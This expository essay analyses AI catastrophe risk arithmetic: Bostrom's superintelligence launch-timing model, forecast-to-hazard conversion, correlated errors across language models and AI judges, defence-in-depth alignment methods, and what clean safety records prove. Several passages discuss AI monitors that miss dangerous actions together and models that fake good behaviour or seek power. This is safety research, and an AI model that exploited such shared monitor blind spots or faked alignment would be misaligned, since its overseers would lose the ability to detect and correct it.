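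This conclusion depends little on the shape of the hazard. Suppose that the same 1% risk returned in each of the following three decades. A person with thirty years to live would lose only about 1.5% of those years in expectation, so removing the first risk would be worth almost as much as before. A recurring risk greatly reduces the value of prevention in Thorstad's model because he counts all future centuries, whereas Jones gets his figure without counting future generations. The effectiveness of the spending could overturn the conclusion, since Jones only assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk.

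### Why Bostrom accepts a 97% risk

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also counts only people alive today, but puts far more weight on how long they might live. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. An average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

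If launching superintelligence carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or x is below 97%. In general, with mortality m0 before the launch and m1 after it, the limit is

x < 1 − m1/m0

if life is equally good before and after. The extinction risk is again a single draw, but the 1,400 years come from a constant hazard that has to stay at 0.07% for many centuries. Bostrom openly assumes this, and calls it conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and other deaths that have nothing to do with ageing.

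However, the figure of 0.07% comes from the deaths of individual young people in peaceful countries, so it includes almost no risk of a global catastrophe. Adding a lasting catastrophe risk to m1 gives these results:

| Catastrophe risk after a successful launch | Life expectancy | Highest acceptable launch risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 years | 97.1% |
| 0.1% a year | 583 years | 93.1% |
| 1% a year | 93 years | 57.1% |
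| 2% a year | 48 years | 17.1% |
| 1% a year, halving every ten years | about 1,210 years | 96.7% |

A constant hazard of 1% a year after launch lowers the maximum acceptable launch risk from 97% to 57%, but a hazard that starts at 1% and halves every decade barely changes it. If the world would also face a constant 1% a year without superintelligence, life expectancy without it would be about 29 years instead of 40, and the maximum acceptable launch risk would be 69%.

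Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons, which would justify assuming a low lasting hazard. This is a milder form of the time of perils hypothesis, because keeping today's people alive for a thousand years requires a less drastic fall in risk than securing an astronomical future. Still, the 97% depends on what happens after the launch as well as on the launch itself.

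Value judgments can lower the limit on acceptable launch risk just as much. A discount rate, which gives less weight to later years, enters the formula in the same way as a constant hazard that applies both with and without AI. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the limit falls to 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 72%.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

Bostrom then allows people to postpone the launch while safety research makes it less risky. Let P be the risk of launching now, and suppose that it falls at a constant proportional rate r. Waiting a little longer reduces the launch risk at the rate rP. But people die at the rate m0 in the meantime, and a share 1 − P of them would have lived to enjoy a successful launch. Waiting also gives the survivors a little more ordinary life, which adds a small term, m1. The gains and losses balance when rP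 + m1 = m0(1 − P), so the best moment to launch is when

P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and it is best to launch when P falls to 18.6%. That takes eight months from a starting risk of 20%, and a little over nine years from 50%. The wait is longest at intermediate rates of progress. From a starting risk of 50%, it is best to launch immediately if research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, because waiting reduces the risk too little, and to wait under two years if research cuts it by 90% a year.

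In a footnote, Bostrom credits a simpler version to a 2021 post by D. Binder, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. Binder balances the state risk of waiting against the step risk of launching, and finds that waiting should stop when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This is because, if Q is the chance that a launch goes well and m is the background hazard, the chance of surviving both a wait of length t and the launch is exp(−mt) × Q, which is highest when Q's proportional growth rate equals m.

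The two rules have nearly the same form, but they can give very different answers depending on whose survival counts. Bostrom uses the 2.5% chance that an individual dies in a given year. Someone who cares only about the survival of humanity would use the annual chance of extinction from other causes. If that is 0.1%, and the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Binder's rule gives a wait of 29 years instead of eight months. By then the launch risk is below 1%.

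A constant 2.5% annual risk of death overstates the harm of a short wait, even for someone who shares the concern for people alive today. It gives the right life expectancy, 40 years, but puts too many deaths in the early years. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 1% of the world's population. Mortality rises with age, and even the heart patient in his surgery comparison faces a gradually increasing risk.

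Suppose instead that the yearly chance of dying starts at 0.77% and rises by 3.7% each year as today's population ages, which still gives a life expectancy of about 40 years. With the current mortality as m0 in the launch formula, the best wait grows from eight months to about eight years if the launch risk starts at 20%, and from nine years to fifteen if it starts at 50%. Only the shape of the mortality hazard has changed, so the advice to launch within months comes largely from assuming that this hazard is constant.

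Bostrom's more elaborate models drop the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. He expects moderate progress before anyone can build a superintelligence, rapid progress for weeks or months once researchers can study the real system, and then diminishing returns. In many of these scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This result depends on the burst of progress, which nobody has observed, and on the finished system being safe to keep during the pause. In one variant, the world becomes more dangerous once the pause begins, doubling everyone's mortality, but this shortens the best pause only modestly.

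### Objections to the surgery comparison

Readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly objected to its value judgments. Jan Kulveit replied that people care about things a count of life-years leaves out, such as whether their children will be happy and whether the world will end. The user habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

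Bostrom answered that he does not endorse this point of view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view and so worth examining separately. He also said that governments in practice come closer to serving their existing citizens than to serving all possible future people. This is a fair defence, but so is habryka's complaint that the paper often states its conclusions without making them conditional on this point of view. The abstract, for example, likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery without that qualification.

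One commenter tested how much values matter by rerunning the waiting model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to eleven years, and life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. A mild concern for the future therefore has about as large an effect as correcting the shape of mortality. The same commenter found that one published wait, for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, should be about 31 years instead of 14.

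Other commenters proposed ways to save today's people without superintelligence, such as ordinary research on ageing, or cryonics, which freezes bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer pause, but he doubted that many people would choose cryonics and noted that longevity research has been slow. He had also modelled a case in which annual mortality falls suddenly to 0.07% before the launch. With a 3% discount rate, the best pause grew longer, but not dramatically, because discounting then matters more than mortality. With a 1.5% rate, some of the best pauses became much longer.

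The user cousin_it objected that some outcomes could be worse than death, since a few powerful people might use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in servitude forever. The formulas have a serious gap here, because they assign a positive value to every year of life after a successful launch. The longer people live, the worse such an outcome would be, so the 1,400 years could count against launching instead of for it.

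Under a constant background hazard, the best moment to launch comes at a fixed level of launch risk. That risk falls during the wait, so if the model gives a three-year wait today, it will give a two-year wait next year. One commenter worried that the wait would never end, because a population with the same life expectancy would get the same three-year answer next year, but this overlooks the fall in launch risk over that year.

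### Turning "by 2100" into a yearly rate

All these models need a hazard for each year or each launch, but forecasters usually give the total chance of a disaster by some date. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, shows how to convert that total into a hazard. He asks whether faster science is worth the risk that it will help terrorists engineer pandemics, and he takes his figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with a good record on short-term questions.

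If the total chance over n years is P and the yearly chance is constant, the yearly chance is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

With forecasts for several dates, the chance of getting through a later period is the chance of surviving to its end divided by the chance of surviving to its beginning. The specialists gave an 8% chance of a severe engineered pandemic by 2050 and 1.22% by 2030. The chance of getting through the twenty years between is therefore 0.92/0.9878, or 93.1%, which works out at 0.35% a year. Clancy does the same for each period:

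| Engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of people | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: total by the end of the period | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Superforecasters: chance per year | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Specialists: total by the end of the period | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Specialists: chance per year | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |

The specialists' yearly risk doubles and then falls to a seventh of its peak. A constant yearly risk calculated from only their figure for 2100 would be 0.14%, which implies a 3.7% chance by 2050, less than half of what they forecast. Clancy cautions that the tournament had only 14 biosecurity specialists and that the changes between periods are weak evidence.

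In his model, AI is a reason present trends might stop being a guide to the future. From the specialists' forecasts, he adds a 5.1% chance of extinction from causes other than engineered pandemics to a 25% chance of explosive economic growth, which he takes as a sign of transformative AI. He converts the total, 30.1% by 2100, to a constant rate of 0.46% a year, though he admits that a constant rate probably does not match what forecasters believe. For his main results he uses a higher rate, 2% a year, most of which comes from judgments about when AI will reach human level.

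If the same 30.1% fell entirely within the 2030s, the total for 2100 would be unchanged but the path to it would be very different:

| | Spread evenly over 2023–2100 | All between 2030 and 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year while the danger lasts | 0.46% | 3.5% |
| Chance that it has happened by 2040 | 7.6% | 30% |
| Chance of it between 2040 and 2100, if it has not | 24% | 0% |

A safeguard ready in 2040 could still act on 78% of the cumulative hazard if the hazard is spread evenly up to 2100, but on none of it if the hazard all falls before 2040. A government therefore can't decide whether to fund quick measures or slow ones from a forecast for 2100 alone.

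The timing also affects whether faster science adds to the risk. In Clancy's basic model, an extra year's worth of science brings forward the date when engineered pandemics become a greater danger, but not the date when the danger ends, so humanity is exposed to it for one more year. The specialists' forecasts imply a 0.023% yearly chance of extinction during the dangerous period. If the same total risk fell within one decade, the yearly chance would be about 0.14%, and an extra year of exposure would add six times as much risk. But if faster science also brought forward the end of the danger by a year, the decade would start and end a year earlier and the total risk would stay the same.

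The choice of forecasters matters even more than this sixfold change, since the specialists' estimate of yearly extinction risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. The verdict also depends on values. If only deaths short of extinction count, faster science is worth the risk on either group's estimates. If extinction also counts and the specialists are right, then in one version of the model faster science is a mistake for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of the world's present welfare. On the superforecasters' estimates, that threshold is vastly higher.

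## Failures that share a cause

Clancy's 30% by 2100 is a single figure for the whole world. Many other arguments about AI combine separate estimates, such as the risk from each developer or the chance that each safeguard fails, and these need an assumption about how often the failures occur together.

If any one failure is enough for a catastrophe, a tendency for failures to occur together lowers the total risk. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 40% if their failures are independent, but 5% if all ten fail in the same circumstances. If a catastrophe requires every safeguard to fail, the same tendency raises the risk. Four safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail 0.01% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if a single cause makes them all fail.

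### The beta-factor model

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Engineers who assess plants with duplicated safety equipment, such as nuclear reactors, often use the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each part's failures comes from a cause that disables every part at once, such as a fire or a maintenance error repeated on every pump, and that the rest are independent. If each of n safeguards fails with probability q, the chance that they all fail is about

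βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

Adding safeguards quickly shrinks the second term but doesn't affect the first. If q is 10% and a tenth of the failures share a cause, four safeguards have a 1% chance of failing together, a hundred times what it would be if they failed independently. With ten safeguards, the chance would still be 1%.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Ten developers, 5% risk each, any one fatal | Four safeguards, 10% risk each, all must fail |
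|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 40% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 37% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 25% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 5% | 10% |

The two columns move in opposite directions and by different amounts. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, the risk from ten developers hardly changes, but four safeguards become a hundred times less effective. Unless most failures share a cause, wrongly assuming independence is therefore a much worse mistake in a reassuring argument about layers of protection than in an alarming one about many sources of danger.

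### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Copies of a program contain the same faults, so running several copies doesn't protect against them. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the programs vote. Its promised reliability depended on the teams making independent mistakes. Knight and Leveson published the first rigorous test of that assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

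Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their output with a trusted reference program's.

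Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. Each of the 27 programs failed on less than 1% of the million tests. Even if each had failed independently on 1% of them, the chance of eight failing together on at least one test would have been only about 1 in 5,000.

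Engineers were already relying on separately written programs. The Airbus A310 had two for its wing flaps and slats, which disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railways also used two, and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. Both designs can work without a vote, but only if at least one program is right. If both programs make the same mistake, the A310's system stays connected and the railway signals don't turn red.

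### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

The students gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Eckhardt and Lee had already worked out in theory how shared difficulties like these could keep failures from being independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) summarises their analysis.

Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Two teams work without any contact, so the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of θ², which equals

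(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is above zero whenever some inputs are harder than others, so the programs fail together more often than that, even if no programmer copied another. This is the frailty effect again, with inputs in place of patients or tasks.

Assuming independence can greatly understate how often programs fail together. If two programs each fail 10% of the time on the hardest 1% of inputs and never on the rest, each fails once in a thousand runs. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million runs, but they do so once in 10,000.

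Littlewood and Miller later extended the analysis to teams that use different methods. Each method then has its own θ, and the covariance between the two θs replaces the variance. Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This benefit depends on the methods having different weaknesses, which using separate teams does not guarantee.

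### The same problem with AI programmers

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry tests. In a million further tests, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

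Most of the faults concerned one piece of geometry. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie nearly in a straight line, the circle through them is very large, but a circle just wide enough to reach the outer two would contain all three. This mistake appeared in programs in every language and from several agent systems.

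Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. If failures had been independent, the group average would have been below one. The figures are consistent with about 18 programs failing on the same 419 tests. A random group of three contains at least two of those programs 31% of the time, which gives an average of 131. More than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which the other two programs in a group could usually outvote. Voting therefore gave little protection against mistakes that many programs shared, though it worked well against unusual ones.

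*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader test, in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, that share was below 30%. Using different models helped more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

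### How often language models make the same errors

Outside programming, too, language models from different companies tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. When wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that pattern continues, better models will fail less often, but a larger share of their failures will coincide.

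Some of this agreement comes from flaws in the tests, because a mistake in the answer key looks the same as an error that every model shares. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and flaws in the test accounted for some of those shared misses.

Shared errors limit what a vote can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models got the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, and the best single model managed 90.5%. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges contains. If the average correlation between the errors of k judges is r, the panel is worth

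k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. For nine judges from seven model families, r was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. However many such judges one adds, the total never exceeds 1/r, or about 2.6.

The judges in Kohli's test had to decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the second follows from the first. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors had been independent. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people, and two thirds of the items came from the groups on which people disagreed moderately or strongly, so some of the 51 may be matters of interpretation. Even so, when the judges were unanimous they were right 91% of the time, far below the 99.99% expected of nine independent judges of their ability.

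For two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both are wrong as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each have a 10% error rate, both will be wrong 1% of the time if their errors are uncorrelated and 4.2% of the time if the correlation is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family, using one method of reading the models' internal states. Pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, which would reduce the 4.2% in this example to 3.3%. Halving one checker's error rate while the correlation stayed at 0.36 would reduce it to 2.9%. Mixing families made less difference in their data than in this example. Both models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the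 time within families and 8.9% across them, and a second method gave a slight difference in the other direction.

### Why pairs are not enough

With three or more safeguards, knowing exactly how often each pair fails together does not determine how often they all fail together. Suppose three safeguards each fail half the time, and every pair is independent. If the third fails exactly when only one of the other two does, the three never fail together. If it fails exactly when the other two both fail or both work, all three fail together 25% of the time. If the three were fully independent, they would all fail together 12.5% of the time. Someone who tested the safeguards two at a time could not tell these cases apart.

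In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems, and all of them failed the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of language models predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% is uncertain because there were so few shared failures, but the gap also appeared on other open-ended tasks. Chen attributes the gap to a small chance that every model fails a problem together, with errors otherwise independent, which is essentially the beta-factor model.

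The form of the question also mattered. For every question on a multiple-choice science test, at least one model chose the right answer, probably because some model will usually pick it by luck. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, there were 10 that every model got wrong. Models that seem diverse on a multiple-choice test may therefore share many more failures in real work.

These measurements cover wrong answers, not attempts to seize power, so they cannot be used to estimate β for catastrophic failures. But they suggest that a β of a tenth may be too low for AI systems that check one another. If four AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and the correlation between any two is 0.3, then under the beta-factor model about a third of their misses have a common cause. All four would miss the same action about 3% of the time, roughly 300 times as often as if they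 were independent.

### Safeguards with the same weaknesses

AI companies increasingly describe their safety approach as defence in depth, in which any one of several layers of protection can fail without disaster. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) warns that extra layers add little protection if they all fail under the same conditions.

Dung and Mai then compared seven methods of aligning AI with seven conditions in which a method might fail. Three of the cheapest methods share almost all their weaknesses. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI that follows written principles, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. According to Dung and Mai, all three could fail if models learn early to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is not much easier than producing one. Advances in capability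 could also defeat all three, the first once AI is far beyond human ability and the other two if capabilities jump suddenly. The three methods share two other weaknesses, including the risk that good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations, which affects six of the seven methods.

Other combinations of safety techniques, such as AI debate and representation engineering, seem less likely to fail together. In AI debate, two systems argue before a human judge, which may expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering reads and alters a model's internal states, so it doesn't depend on anyone judging the model's answers. In Dung and Mai's analysis, the only clear weakness the two methods share is poor generalisation from training.

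Dung and Mai base their analysis on judgment rather than experiments, and they call it exploratory. In their summary table, they mark iterated amplification as free of two weaknesses that they write elsewhere it may have. A list of shared weaknesses also doesn't show how often two methods would fail together, because a weakness they share may be unlikely to make either one fail.

Their practical advice holds up better, because it follows from the arithmetic. They argue that a method with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. Suppose a company has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that also fails 10% of the time, with half its failures due to a cause it shares with the first, leaves a 5.3% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, leaves a 3% chance.

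### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, applies the idea of layers to humanity. It describes four ways to survive: the science is too hard for AI ever to become extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AI has goals that leave people alive, or people can reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy them. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

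Cappelen and colleagues define each layer's chance of failing as conditional on the earlier layers having failed, so independence is "not assumed". Multiplying these chances is therefore correct however closely the layers are connected, even though it looks like the mistake of multiplying safeguards as if they were independent.

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk for a pessimist, who gives each of four layers a 10% chance of success, and for a strong optimist, who gives each 90%. The risk is 66% for the pessimist and 0.01% for the optimist. For someone who thinks the two are equally likely to be right, the correct answer is the average of these risks, 33%. Giving every layer the average chance of success, 50%, would wrongly produce a risk of 6.25%.

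The reason is that a failure of the first layer is evidence that the pessimist is right. It raises the chance of that from 50% to 90%, which lowers the second layer's chance of success from 50% to 18%. A reader who fills in the formula by considering each layer separately will assume independence without noticing.

Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to the four stories "structurally independent", but later acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, since any AI in conflict with humanity would also be harder to control. This kind of correlation raises the risk, so it strengthens their main conclusion that the risk is at least about 5% on reasonable estimates. The strong optimist's estimate of one in ten thousand, by contrast, requires each layer to remain 90% reliable after all the earlier ones have failed.

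### Carlsmith's six stages

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also multiplies conditional chances, but his stages lead toward catastrophe. His estimates for the period up to 2070 are:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build it: 80%.
3. Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that do: 40%.
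4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage: 65%.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives about 5%. Each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having happened, so the calculation doesn't assume that the stages are independent. It also doesn't assume a constant hazard, because it uses no hazard rate, only a total probability by a certain date.

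Yudkowsky objects to estimates of this form and calls the error behind them the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to give each stage a moderate probability, so anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by dividing the path to it into enough stages. People also forget to condition each stage on the ones before, and overlook other paths to the same result. A favourite example is the forecaster Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six hurdles and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. But a candidate who has cleared one hurdle is probably stronger than he seemed. If the chance had been 50% at the first hurdle and 80% at each of the others, the total would have been about 16%.

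Carlsmith can reply that his stages are explicitly conditional, which answers the formal part of the objection. The psychological part is harder to dismiss, because people may write "given the earlier stages" and still not adjust their numbers enough. The total is sensitive to such errors, since raising the two 40% figures to 60% would more than double it, to about 12%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

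Still, the objection doesn't show that a staged estimate is too low. People can also set conditional probabilities too high, and leaving a necessary stage out of the estimate doesn't make that stage certain to happen. A critic has to explain which figure is wrong and why, or name a path to catastrophe that avoids one of the stages. The same objection applies to reassuring arguments based on layers of safeguards, where each added layer seems to make disaster less likely.

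### Does every extra AI add a new chance of disaster?

In their discussion of oversight, Cappelen and colleagues argue that humanity could survive for thousands of years only by keeping the risk extremely low over "a large number of somewhat independent events", involving different AI systems in different places. They add that small risks tend to accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated.

Small risks accumulate, but the total may be limited when they share a cause. If 1,000 AI systems each carry an independent 0.1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Suppose instead that the 0.1% reflects doubt about a training method that all the systems share. There is a 10% chance that the method is flawed, in which case each system has a 1% risk, and otherwise the risk is zero. Each system still has a 0.1% risk, and the risks are far from perfectly correlated, but the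 chance of at least one disaster cannot exceed 10%, however many systems people build.

Cappelen and colleagues' second argument is that safety will sometimes fall behind new capabilities, and that enough of these dangerous periods would eventually destroy humanity. This implies that the dangerous periods keep coming and do not become safer fast enough for the cumulative hazard to level off, though it does not assume a constant hazard.

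The evidence that models from different companies make the same errors counts against treating ten developers as ten independent risks, for example when adding up a monthly cap across companies. But the beta-factor table shows that the chance of at least one failure falls substantially only if a large share of the failures have a common cause. The expected number of failures doesn't change, since ten developers with a 5% risk each have an average of half a failure between them whether or not the failures are independent. A common cause makes disasters less frequent but larger, because several developers fail at once. That could be worse if a single failure is survivable, since nobody can learn from the first failure before the others follow.

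It also matters whether one developer's AI could stop another's. Suppose ten developers each have their own safety method, each method has an independent 5% chance of being flawed, and a regulator considers requiring them all to use the same one. If any single failure would be fatal, a common method reduces the total risk from 40% to 5%. If one sound system could contain the rest, it raises the risk from one in ten trillion to 5%.

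## What a record without catastrophe can show

AI systems have handled many billions of requests, and none has led to a catastrophe. This record is evidence that the risk is low, but it is less conclusive than many people think, because a long run without failures would also be expected if failures were merely rare. The strength of the evidence depends on how long the record is and whether the future will resemble the period it covers.

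### The rule of three

Suppose a system has completed n runs without a failure, and every run carried the same independent chance p of one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly reject any p that would have made the record less than 5% likely, so the highest value they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

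p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a failure rate after a run of tests with no failures is about three divided by the number of tests. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be one in a hundred. After a million, it could still be three in a million, or 3,000 in a billion. A developer who wanted to show that a billion runs carry a total risk of at most 1% would need about 300 billion clean tests.

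The rule also works for time, with years in place of runs:

| Clean record | Highest yearly risk it still allows |
|---|---|
| Four years of widely used AI chatbots | 53% |
| Sixty years of nuclear deterrence | 5% |
| 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 67,000 |
| Two million years of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 670,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true risk may be far lower or even zero. Hardly anyone believes that chatbots carry a 53% yearly risk of catastrophe, but the reasons for rejecting that figure have to come from evidence other than four years without a catastrophe. The nuclear record is more informative. At a risk of 10% a year, sixty years without nuclear war would have been only 0.2% likely, so Hellman was right to rule that figure out. But the chance would have been 55% at 1% a year and 94% at 0.1%, so the record gives little basis for choosing between those two rates.

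A clean record supports an even weaker forecast than many people would guess. Suppose an observer starts with no idea of the hazard rate and treats every value as equally likely. After a time T without failure, the rates that remain plausible follow a gamma distribution with a shape of 1 and a mean of 1/T. The chance of getting through a further time t is then

T/(T + t)

which is one half when t equals T. However long a system has run without failing, this observer should expect only an even chance that it will run that long again. Littlewood and Strigini drew attention to this result in a 1993 paper on software that must almost never fail. Someone with good independent reasons to expect a low rate can be more confident, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons and not from the record.

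### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

The US aviation regulator's limit for flight software is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, showing that a piece of software meets this limit would take three billion hours of testing without a catastrophic failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would cut this to about 342 years.

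In their 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered the possible ways around this problem and rejected them all. Reliability growth models still require excessive testing. Combining several separately written programs would help if they failed independently, but nobody can establish that by experiment at such low failure rates. Knight and Leveson had already tested 27 student programs and found that they failed together far more often than independent programs would have.

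Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

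These results don't show that the software is unsafe. Airliners have used software for decades, with a very good record. Their engineers rely on simple designs, careful reviews and backup systems to make failure unlikely, and use tests mainly to catch mistakes. Nobody has a comparable method for designing a large language model, whose behaviour comes from training, so AI developers have to rely much more on tests.

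### What an old version's record is worth

The arithmetic so far applies only if the system stays the same, but companies keep changing their software. Littlewood, Strigini and others have since developed conservative Bayesian methods for this problem. An assessor states only the beliefs she can justify, and the method calculates the most pessimistic result consistent with them.

Suppose an old version has completed a million runs without failure, and an assessor is 99% sure that an update did no harm. If the update did do harm, the new failure rate could be anything. The new version then completes 1,000 runs without failure. A failure rate far above one in a thousand would probably have shown up in those runs, and a rate far below it would add little to the expected failure rate, so the worst case is about one in a thousand. A version with that rate has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs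 without failure. In the worst case, the assessor's 1% doubt therefore adds 0.01 × 0.37 × 0.001, or 3.7 in a million, to the expected failure rate. This addition is larger than the upper limit of three in a million from the old version's record, and further testing of the old version would not reduce it.

Littlewood, Strigini and two colleagues showed in 2020 that even if an assessor is certain a new version is at least as good as the old one, she is not justified in applying her beliefs about the old version to it. Suppose the old version was equally likely to fail once in 100 runs or once in 10,000. The new version is ten times better in the first case and just as good in the second, so it fails once in 1,000 runs or once in 10,000. It then completes 500 test runs without failing. If the assessor applies her beliefs about the old version, she will expect the new one to fail about once in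 6,000 runs. The correct figure is about once in 2,200.

A version that fails once in 100 runs would almost certainly fail within 500 tests, while one that fails once in 1,000 has a 61% chance of passing them all. Lowering the worst version's failure rate therefore makes it harder to detect. AI developers face the same difficulty if training removes the frequent failures and leaves the rare ones.

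### A case where a constant rate is reasonable

Some records are long enough, and their conditions stable enough, to support a strong conclusion. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival to put an upper bound on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural dangers nobody has yet identified.

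Snyder-Beattie and colleagues explicitly assume a constant hazard, and they have evidence for it because the fossil records of many groups of species fit a constant risk of extinction fairly well. They compared each possible extinction rate with one so low that survival was practically certain, and set the upper limit at the rate that would have made survival a tenth as likely. For a record of t years, the limit is 2.3/t, slightly lower than the 3/t given by the rule of three because it uses a threshold of 10% instead of 5%. They get a limit of one in 87,000 a year from the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, and one in 870,000 from the two million years of the genus *Homo*.

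The same formula limits the average rate over the period even if the rate wasn't constant. But using that average to predict the next century requires the present rate to be no higher than the past average. This is plausible for natural dangers, since asteroid impacts haven't become more frequent and people now live on every continent.

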